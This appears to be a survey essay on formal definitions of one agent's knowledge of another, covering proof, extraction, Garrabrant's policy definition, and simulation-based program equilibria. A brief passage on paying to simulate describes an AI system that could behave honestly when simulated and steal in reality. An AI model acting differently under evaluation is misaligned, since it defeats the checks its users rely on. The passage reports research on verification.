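Pucella's definition sets no limit on the length of a derivation. If an agent has a rule for computing one hash, HashBot's move follows after about 10¹⁵ applications of that rule, so the agent counts as knowing the move as soon as it has read the code. The definition therefore fails the budget test. Pucella fixes this by using rules for which a fast procedure can decide what follows from what. Limiting the length of derivations would also work, and would give the proof criterion.

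### Extracting what a machine knows

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff founded the theory of zero-knowledge proofs, in which one machine, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A prover can use a similar method to show that it knows a password without revealing it. Cryptographers therefore needed to define what it means for a machine to know something.

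Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich published a precise definition of knowledge in 1992. A prover knows a secret if a fixed program, the extractor, can obtain the secret by running the prover. The extractor may run the prover many times and return it to an earlier point to ask a different question.

A protocol by Claus Schnorr shows how this works. Leaving out the parts that let the verifier check the answers, it has three steps:

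1. The prover has a secret number x. It chooses a random number r and commits itself to it.
2. The verifier sends a random number c.
3. The prover answers with r + c × x.

Suppose x is 7 and r is 3. The extractor runs the prover until it has chosen r, asks with c = 2 and gets 17. It then returns the prover to the moment after it chose r, asks with c = 5 and gets 38. The difference between the answers is 21 and the difference between the questions is 3, so the secret is 21/3 = 7. The verifier can't do this, because it gets only one answer for each r. (The real protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime, so a single answer reveals nothing about x.)

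A prover without the secret could prepare for one value of c and hope that the verifier sends it. Bellare and Goldreich allow for such luck with a number κ, the chance of passing that doesn't count as evidence of knowledge. If a prover passes with a probability p greater than κ, the extractor must find the secret in an average number of steps of at most

(a polynomial in the length of the problem) / (p − κ).

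A prover that passes only slightly more often than κ may therefore take the extractor a long time.

Extraction resembles conditional description length with a time limit, because the extractor is a short, fast program that outputs the secret when given the prover. But extraction is stricter. The same extractor must work for every secret, so a program that simply prints C doesn't qualify, whereas conditional description length allows a different program for each secret. The extractor also can't read the prover's code, so a secret in an unused comment doesn't count.

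We can apply the same idea to knowledge of another agent by having the extractor query A about what B will do. If A uses the reversed model, the extractor gets the wrong answer. An extractor that corrected for the reversal would get wrong answers from every accurate model. The criterion therefore passes the error test, as long as the extractor can't check B's move independently.

For HashBot, the extractor must have much less than 11.6 days. Given that long, it could run the loop itself, and every machine would count as knowing HashBot's move. An extractor with an hour can get the move from a machine that has already computed it, but not from one that has only read the code. With a single HashBot, a guess would pass half the time, so we again need a family of them.

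### Acting on any function of a fact

In *Knowledge is Freedom* (2018), Scott Garrabrant proposed a definition of knowledge that doesn't require the agent to answer anything. He considers a set of environments the agent might be in. A policy assigns an action to each environment, whether or not the agent can tell which one it is in. P is the set of policies the agent could carry out. A fact φ is a function that gives each environment e a value, such as "yes" if the sky is blue there and "no" if it isn't.

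To test whether the agent knows φ, choose a policy from P for each value of φ, and write c(f) for the policy chosen for the value f. Combine them into one policy p that follows whichever of them fits the actual value:

p(e) = c(φ(e))(e)

The agent knows φ if P contains p for every such choice. For example, suppose an agent can press a red button in every environment, or a green one in every environment. It knows whether the sky is blue only if it can also press red when the sky is blue and green when it isn't.

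Garrabrant illustrates partial knowledge with a fact that has four values and an agent that has four actions. To apply this to opponents, suppose A plays two rounds against B, so A's four actions are CC, CD, DC and DD. A sees none of B's moves during play. B is one of four programs:

| | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Written in Python | Program 1 | Program 2 |
| Written in C++ | Program 3 | Program 4 |

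If A could carry out every function from B's program to its own actions, it would have 4⁴ = 256 policies. With less knowledge it has fewer:

| What A can find out | Number of policies | Does A know B's move before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | No |
| B's move | 16 | Yes |
| B's program | 256 | Yes |
| B's program, but only after the first round | 32 | No |
| B's program after the first round, but only if A cooperates in that round | 18 | No |
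| Either B's move or its language, but not both | 28 | No |

The definition passes the object test because it distinguishes knowing B's move (16 policies) from knowing which program B is (256 policies). It also covers knowledge that the agent gets late or has to give something up to get. In the row with 32 policies, A must choose its first move without knowing B's program but can make its second move depend on it.

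In the last row, A has time to investigate either B's move or B's language before it must act, but not both. It has all 16 policies of an agent that knows B's move, and 12 more. But it can't play DD if B defects and choose according to B's language if B cooperates, because that requires learning both. P doesn't contain this combination, so by the definition A doesn't know B's move. Garrabrant noticed that an agent can lose knowledge in this way by gaining options.

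A may also have a report of B's move that is wrong in a few environments. A then can't reliably carry out every function of B's move, but it can match B's actions most of the time. A predictor that is 99 per cent accurate in Newcomb's problem has this kind of partial knowledge.

#### Knowing one's own action

Garrabrant's definition implies that an agent with at least two available actions can't know which one it will take. If it could, then for two of those actions, a and b, it could choose b whenever it chooses a, and a whenever it doesn't, but no environment is consistent with that policy.

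A and B can't both know the other's move if every policy of A's could occur together with every policy of B's. If they both did, A could copy B's move while B did the opposite of A's, which is impossible. The same limit applies to Wolpert's devices. A and B can still know each other's code, which their designers fixed before play.

The two FairBots each prove that the other will cooperate, but neither can respond in every possible way. If one of them defected in response to the proof, the proof would not exist. Garrabrant's definition is therefore more demanding than the proof criterion.

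#### What the agent could do

The definition relies on what an agent could do, and Garrabrant admits he is confused about what "could" means. A deterministic program has only one policy, so in one sense it couldn't have acted on any other. If P contained only this policy, every choice of policies would select that one, and the program would count as knowing every fact. HashBot would then count as knowing everything about its opponent, even though it ignores its input.

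One reader suggested also requiring that, for any two values of the fact, the agent have some policy that can lead to different actions in environments with those values. HashBot has no such policy, so it would no longer count as knowing anything about its opponent.

A related problem is that an agent may lose knowledge under the definition by committing to rule out some of its policies, even though it has learned nothing false and forgotten nothing. In Drescher's problem, a program that computes the prediction and then takes one box regardless has the prediction in its memory. It can't make its choice of boxes depend on the prediction if we count only the actions it would really take, but it can if we count what its designer could have written.

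The reversed model raises the same question, because an agent can match B's move every time by doing the opposite of the model's recommendation, but can't if it trusts the model. Garrabrant's definition passes the error test only if we don't count doing the opposite as something the agent could do.

HashBot causes more problems as an opponent. It makes the same move in every logically possible environment, so its move has only one possible value. Combining policies according to that value gives a policy the agent already had, so every agent counts as knowing HashBot's move. This includes an agent with an hour, which should count as ignorant under the budget test.

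A reader proposed that the alternatives should be models in the agent's head instead of real parallel worlds. Garrabrant agreed that the environments should represent the agent's beliefs. He suspected that an agent "could" do whatever some underlying proof process can't rule out. The opponent with an hour would then consider both of HashBot's moves possible and couldn't match its action to the correct one. This repairs the definition for HashBot but brings back the proof criterion and its budget.

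Another reader asked why anyone should define knowledge in terms of decisions. Garrabrant replied with the example of an agent that can use magic if and only if it believes it can. Garrabrant argued that the agent should believe it can, but that only a theory of decisions can explain why. The reader objected that decision theory is for situations that respond to what an agent decides, since a world that can respond to an agent's internal state can also punish the agent for using any particular theory. But the reader found two of Garrabrant's other reasons strong. One was that an agent with limited time must decide what to think about, including which theorem to try to prove next. The other was that misleading conditionals, like those in Slepnev's model, arise when an agent proves what it will do before it has decided.

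### Information that an agent does not use

A simpler definition might leave out what an agent could do and consider only the information it contains. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) tried to say in purely physical terms what it means for knowledge to build up in part of a closed system. One candidate was mutual information, which measures how many fewer yes-or-no questions we need to ask about one thing after looking at another. It resembles the information that Ruffini's regulator shares with the world, but it applies to probability distributions instead of individual texts.

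Flint's counterexample is a computer in a shipping container. The computer uses a camera to find an object and records its position. Light from the object also reaches the computer's metal case and leaves tiny physical changes there. The case may then contain as much information about the object's position as the computer's memory does, although nothing can use that information.

One reader answered that the light also carries traces of many other things, so we may learn nothing about the object from the marks on the case unless we already know about those things. Another readily accepted that even a rock has knowledge, since a patient enough observer could extract it. Flint replied that he wanted to know what a machine is ready to act on. He would want to switch off a robot vacuum cleaner that had unexpectedly learned human psychology, but would be less worried by one that had only recorded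 videos of people.

Flint therefore turns to action in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. He compares two computer-driven go-karts. One uses a camera to plan each turn, while the other drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. Suppose we freeze the world just before a right turn and swap in a left turn. The kart that plans will do worse than if it had approached a left turn normally, while the other kart will do just as well. Adding a hard drive that records everything gives the second kart a lot of information but doesn't change its result.

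Flint proposes moving an agent from one environment to another and comparing its performance with what it would have achieved had it started in the second. A larger shortfall means the agent knew more about the first environment.

This test works well for HashBot. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies is trying to match HashBot. Just before the opponent moves, we replace HashBot with a version that makes the opposite move. An opponent that has finished the loop will lose, while one that had only an hour will still be guessing. An opponent with a reversed model would win after the swap, so the proposal also passes the error test.

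But Flint found a counterexample to this proposal too. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. Nobody's actions depended on the map, yet the crew still seems to have been gaining knowledge. One reader, Charlie Steiner, answered that we count the map as knowledge because we expect that people could read it.

Garrabrant's definition allows for this, since it covers what the crew could have done with the map as well as what they did. Another reader, johnswentworth, described a similar model from economics in which a lack of information limits an agent's choices. A medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart must treat them the same. If someone gives him a piece of paper whose symbols depend on the kind of iron, he can treat them differently. Similarly, a friend's note with HashBot's move on it would contain only one bit, but it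 would let an opponent with an hour respond differently to each move.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Someone can also know what another agent will achieve without knowing how the agent will achieve it. In *Vingean agency*, Abram Demski calls such an agent Vingean, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

In Demski's example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He can't predict what she will do, but he knows her goals and expects her to do at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If Alice wants to reach the station as soon as possible and Bob's best route takes 40 minutes, he can expect her within 40 minutes without knowing which streets she will take. By Garrabrant's definition, Bob may know whether she will arrive in time to meet him, since he can act on that, without knowing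 her route.

This reverses the complexity comparison, because Bob's prediction depends on Alice being at least as capable as he is. If he learned enough to work out her route himself, he could predict her without thinking about her goals. Demski describes a range between these extremes, where Alice and Bob each know some things the other doesn't. A reader added that an agent's place in this range depends on how much computing the observer can do.

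Demski also argued that Bob has little use for a separate model of Alice's beliefs. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. One reader offered a counterexample in which Alice has just discovered general relativity and Bob is a mediocre physicist. Bob knows that she thinks time and space are relative, but he doesn't know what this means and still has to use Newton's physics for his own predictions. Demski thought that Bob could adopt her claim as one of his own beliefs without fully understanding it. But Demski was less sure about a case in which Alice fills a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't read. Bob might then need a separate model just to predict what she will write.

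Bob's method works only if he is right about Alice's goals and abilities. The method also applies to Scriven's avoider. A predictor can know that an avoider with a larger budget will prove it wrong without knowing which way the avoider will turn.

HashBot is as hard to predict as many capable agents. But an opponent with an hour can't use Bob's method on it, because HashBot has no goal that would make one move more likely than the other.

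## Simulating the other agent, 2019 to 2026

An opponent with two weeks can predict HashBot by running its code, without knowing anything about its goals. Under the simulation criterion, A knows B if A can run B on the relevant input and get B's action within A's budget. A doesn't have to understand B's code, or even see it. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an AI model that outsiders can query but can't inspect. They also regard a successful simulation as a kind of proof, since the run establishes what the program does.

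This criterion comes close to comparing A's computing power with B's, because A needs at least as many steps as B takes on that input unless A finds a shortcut. But B's description length doesn't matter, and neither does computing power that B doesn't use.

### Does a predictor need a copy?

One argument for the criterion is that nothing less than a simulation could predict a person reliably. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines someone in front of the boxes in Newcomb's problem who remembers Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who told him off for hiding candy bars. The person counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd.

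To predict this choice, the predictor must also predict the memory and what the person does with it. A person could base the choice on any memory or feeling, so Aaronson argues that anyone who can reliably predict the choice can predict everything else about the person. He calls the task "you-complete". He also defines "you" as anything that can predict your future behaviour, so the predictor contains a second you. The person at the boxes can't tell whether they are the original or the copy. They should therefore take one box, because if they are the copy, their choice determines whether the predictor puts in the $1,000,000.

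A reader named Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box the person picks, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Another, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people can base a choice on anything at all, because their computing power is limited. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor must be able to predict the choice and anything the choice might depend on. Wolfgang also pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether the person knew and accepted it.

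Wolfgang's objections seem right. HashBot's move depends on its whole computation, but the version that throws away the result and cooperates is easy to predict from its code. Someone who firmly decided years ago to take one box is more like that version, even if he could have counted letters instead. Aaronson's argument therefore applies to people who actually let the choice depend on everything in their heads.

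The same example shows that the simulation criterion is too strict as a general definition of knowledge. An opponent with an hour can't finish running the second program, but it can still know what the program will do.

### Two programs that run each other

Suppose a player of the Prisoner's Dilemma copies whatever its opponent would do against it:

```
def mimic(opponent):
    return run(opponent, code_of(mimic))
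```

`mimic` makes the same move as its opponent when it plays a program that always cooperates or always defects. But when two copies of `mimic` play each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever. FairBot avoids this by looking for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three programs were ones that ignored it and played at random. The programming language for a later tournament included a safe way to simulate opponents.

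### Stopping by chance

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem by making the program sometimes act without looking. His ε-grounded FairBot, called GroundedBot here, cooperates immediately with a small probability e:

```
def groundedbot(opponent):
    if random() < e:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent, code_of(groundedbot))
```

When two GroundedBots meet, each starts a chain in which one program runs the next. If e is 0.1, each program has a 10 per cent chance of being the last. The last one cooperates, the one that ran it copies this move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

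The average chain contains ten runs, including the first. It has more than 50 about once in 200 games. Lewis and Richardson's argument against mutual prediction doesn't apply, although the two programs are equally powerful. In the simplest case their requirements were p ≥ a + 1 and a ≥ p + 1, which can't both be true. Here a player runs its opponent only 90 per cent of the time, so the average lengths satisfy

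p = 1 + 0.9a  and  a = 1 + 0.9p,

and both equations hold when p and a are 10.

Against a program that always defects, GroundedBot cooperates 10 per cent of the time and defects 90 per cent of the time. The defector earns 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. Defecting occasionally doesn't help either, because a program that defects with probability q earns 2 − 0.8q. Since GroundedBot sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent, it earns 0.9 against a constant defector, compared with the 1 it would have earned by always defecting.

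A smaller e reduces this loss but makes the chains longer:

| e | Average number of runs | What a constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |

If e were above 0.5, always defecting would pay more than cooperating.

Oesterheld compares GroundedBot to tit-for-tat, but GroundedBot plays only one round, so it responds to its simulation of the other program instead of to a previous round. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into single-round programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

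GroundedBot doesn't need its opponent to share its code or method, and it also cooperates with the FairBot that searches for proofs. If PA proves that FairBot cooperates with GroundedBot, it can also prove that GroundedBot cooperates, since GroundedBot either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. FairBot would then find that proof and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem FairBot cooperates.

Its main practical weakness is that it may take a long time to run, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes. Against HashBot, it cooperates immediately 10 per cent of the time and otherwise takes 11.6 days.

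### More than two players

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents may never finish. If e is 0.1, each run starts 1.8 further runs on average, so the expected number of runs grows exponentially. A formula in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a one-in-nine chance that the process ever stops.

The same paper solves this by having the programs share a list of random numbers. Suppose e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.88, 0.04.

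1. Each program looks for the first number below 0.1. It comes after three others, so each program acts as if three rounds have already taken place.
2. To find out what happened in the first of these rounds, the program runs all the players on the list with its first three numbers removed. The list now starts with 0.04, so they act immediately.
3. For the second round it removes only two numbers, and for the third only one. The simulated players see the results of the earlier rounds.
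4. The program then chooses its real move in response to all three rounds.

Simulated players can't tell that they are in a simulation, because a real list could have started at the same number. The process always stops, since each simulation uses a shorter part of the list before it reaches 0.04. If the programs store results instead of recomputing them, the average running time is also finite.

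With a shared list, such programs can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. This is nearly the same result that Tennenholtz got by comparing texts.

Without shared randomness, simulation achieves less. In an example from the paper, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A single defector takes 14, and the others get nothing. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce a fair split that leaves everyone with 9, whatever the third pirate does.

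Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays fixed within each simulation. Each of the other two pirates, simulating separately, sees it defect with probability 3/4. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate earns 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, it earns about 10.66. Either way, it earns more than it would by cooperating.

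With a shared list, the other two pirates would see the defection at the same time and could both hire lawyers. A simulation shows only what a program did with one set of random numbers. Programs that compare texts would detect that the first pirate had submitted a different program even in games where it happened to cooperate, so they wouldn't need the list.

Simulating an opponent more than once can help with this. In another of the paper's games, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 is fair, player 2 can gain by being greedy a quarter of the time. It then receives the money with probability 3/4 and keeps $3 of it on average, so it earns $2.25 overall, compared with $2 if it is always fair. If player 1 sends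 the money only when player 2 is fair in two independent simulations, the same strategy receives the money with probability 9/16 and earns only about $1.69.

If every player's action changes each payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do, the paper's programs can sustain the same payoffs without shared randomness as with it, except those that require the players to coordinate their random choices. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, because defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and subtracts 2 from the other's.

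### Behaviour and text

The same paper calls a program simulationist if it uses the other programs' code only by running it on the players' own programs or on other simulationist programs. CliqueBot isn't simulationist, because it compares texts. GroundedBot is simulationist, so adding a comment to its opponent's code doesn't change how GroundedBot behaves.

Defining exactly when two programs behave in the same way is hard. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, compared CliqueBot with a program that defects if its opponent is different from it and otherwise cooperates. Each program cooperates only with its own text, so the two respond differently to the same opponents even though they seem to follow the same rule. Oesterheld replied that the definition of simulationist programs partly deals with this problem, since it specifies which programs one may use to test an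 opponent. He also said that researchers usually don't define robustness formally, and that a game theorist who came to see his work at a conference found this strange.

### Paying to simulate

In the games so far, simulating the other player doesn't reduce a player's payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to find out the other's move.

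In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could tell it to steal all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and walks away. Bobble then gives her part of the source code, so she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the system and see what it will do.

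This can't make Bobble completely honest. If it were, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it without checking, and Bobble could then steal. There is an equilibrium in which Bobble steals 7 per cent of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts without checking. Neither can do better:

- If Alice trusts without checking, she makes 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250 on average.
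- If she simulates, she avoids the theft but pays the programmer, and makes 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000 = $16,250.
- If Bobble is honest, it makes $25,000.
- If Bobble steals, it gets $150,000 with probability 1/6, which is also $25,000 on average.

Both are better off than if Alice had walked away, although that outcome remains an equilibrium too. If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because her probability has to make honesty and theft equally good for Bobble, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays the programmer. Bobble, however, would steal just 1 per cent of the time.

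Kovařík and colleagues proved that simulation can make both players better off in a wide class of games in which lack of trust is the only obstacle. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can help only the simulator. It can also hurt the simulator, as in this game, where the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

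Without simulation, the column player chooses left, which is better for it whatever the row player does, so the row player chooses down and gets 2. Now suppose the row player can simulate the column player without losing any payoff, and always does so before making its best reply. The column player then gets 1 from left and 2 from right, so it chooses right, and the row player gets only 1. Like Drescher's agent, which computes its predictor's output, the row player would do better if it couldn't find out the other's move. Simulation can even harm both players if they can cooperate only while the simulated player keeps some privacy.

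### Simulating an agent that randomizes

Alice's programmer can tell her exactly what Bobble's system will do, but if the system tosses a coin after the simulation, the programmer may learn only how likely it is to steal. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) compares the two cases using rock-paper-scissors. If a robot chooses each move with probability 1/3, learning these probabilities doesn't help its opponent, but an opponent who learns the robot's next move can win every game. In terms of the object test, a simulator that learns only the probabilities knows the robot's policy but not its action.

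In their trust game, Alice again risks $100,000, but an honest robot earns her and its owner, Bob, only $20,000 each, and a simulation costs $2,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that gives her a positive average return. A robot that cooperates with probability p gives her an average of 20,000p − 100,000(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 5/6. So Bob does best with a robot that cooperates just often enough for Alice to trust it. But then trusting it earns her too little to recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate. In the only equilibrium, she walks away, as she would if she couldn't simulate.

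Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Partial trust earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs Alice only $25,000 if it doesn't. If the robot cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, Alice switches to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. This gives him a reason not to go below 88 per cent, and at that level Alice makes enough to pay for the simulation. In one equilibrium, Bob usually submits a robot that cooperates about 88 per cent of the time but occasionally submits one that always steals. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts partially without checking, and both make a profit.

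### Simulations inside simulations

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine a device that simulates two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the result to both agents together before they play.

A single simulation doesn't lead the agents to cooperate. Only the real agents see a simulation, so they can tell that they are real. Because nothing comes after their choice, they have no reason to cooperate, and they defect whatever they saw in the simulation. The simulated agents therefore have no reason to cooperate either.

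If the simulated agents and the agents they see also have devices, the process needs a way to end. So the device does not run a simulation 1 per cent of the time, which makes the average number of simulations 99. An agent that has just watched 30 simulations may be real or part of the 31st.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being real, in which case it gains 1 by defecting. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real agent loses 1. Defecting therefore changes an agent's average payoff by 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98, so it cooperates.

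This is equivalent to repeating the game with a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last, which is the only round that counts towards the payoffs. The players don't know which round is last. Kovarik and colleagues proved that the two settings have the same equilibria, including unfair ones. For example, one agent could force the other to accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

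The agents in this game see what copies of each other did after watching fewer simulations, but they never see each other's current move. They have to infer the rest from the strategies they expect each other to use. Players in a repeated game are in the same position.

### Language models that read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can predict what a program will do from its code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked a model whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They determined the correct answer by running the program.

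The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers had removed comments and revealing strategy names. When they also replaced every other name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell to 84.2 per cent. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code rose from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent when it had to reason step by step. Programs that choose at random were harder to predict.

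By the simulation criterion, anyone able to run the programs would know the answer for every deterministic one, including those the models got wrong. The models had a weaker kind of knowledge, which was often right and didn't require running the programs. Step-by-step reasoning may have helped partly because it let a model trace what the program does, which is close to simulating it.

In a second experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The programs received each other's code as input. Before writing a new program, the model could also read the opponent's previous one and see how the earlier stages had gone. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and a third group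 to deceive when it helped. They repeated each pairing ten times.

The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to rely on variants of tit-for-tat, which respond only to moves. The model still adapted to its opponents when it rewrote its program between stages. GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs written after the first stage as showing no response to the opponent's previous program.

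Before choosing a move, one program in the coin game simulated the opponent's reply to each option. It generated these replies with a simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's code, so the accuracy of its predictions depended on how closely the opponent followed that rule.

Glass replaced the programs with short documents in ordinary language. In his game, one player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money equally or take all of it. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and applied the deciding player's strategy. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles.

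The winner was Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Eight of the nine strategies shared with it. The strategy that always takes the money came last because only the strategy that always shares shared with it.

Two copies of Mirror face the same problem as two copies of `mimic`. Mirror's text is equally consistent with both copies sharing and with both taking. Claude chose to share. A simulation of the text would never have reached an answer, so the cooperation depended on how Claude interpreted the text. The same model made the decisions that Mirror had to predict, which makes Mirror's perfect record less impressive than it would be against independent players.

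### The right input and the right random bits

When A simulates B, it learns what B does on one input. One simulation of HashBot is enough to learn its whole policy, but only because the code shows that HashBot ignores its input. The program `patient` may cooperate with a short opponent and defect against a longer one, so simulating it against the first doesn't show what it does against the second. In principle there are infinitely many opponents to try.

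The simulated input also has to match the real one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is easy, because B's input is A's code, which A can supply. It is harder if B can notice anything else about its situation. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that Bobble's system can't tell when Alice is simulating it, or at least can't react. If it could do both, Bobble could program it to be honest in every simulation and steal in reality. Alice would pay $7,000 for a simulation that showed the system being honest, and then lose her $100,000.

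A can run B on the right input and still misuse the result. The agent in the error test runs B perfectly and then predicts the opposite move. The simulation criterion counts this agent as knowing B because it obtains B's action. To pass the error test, the criterion would have to require that A predict the action the simulation produced.

If B chooses at random, A also needs B's random bits to predict its move. Suppose B cooperates half the time. GroundedBot's simulation of B tosses its own coin, so its result matches B's real move only half the time, however many steps it runs. Kosoy's predictor avoided this problem because it had the agent's random bits in advance. If B tosses its coin only after A has finished, A can at best learn the probability of each move.
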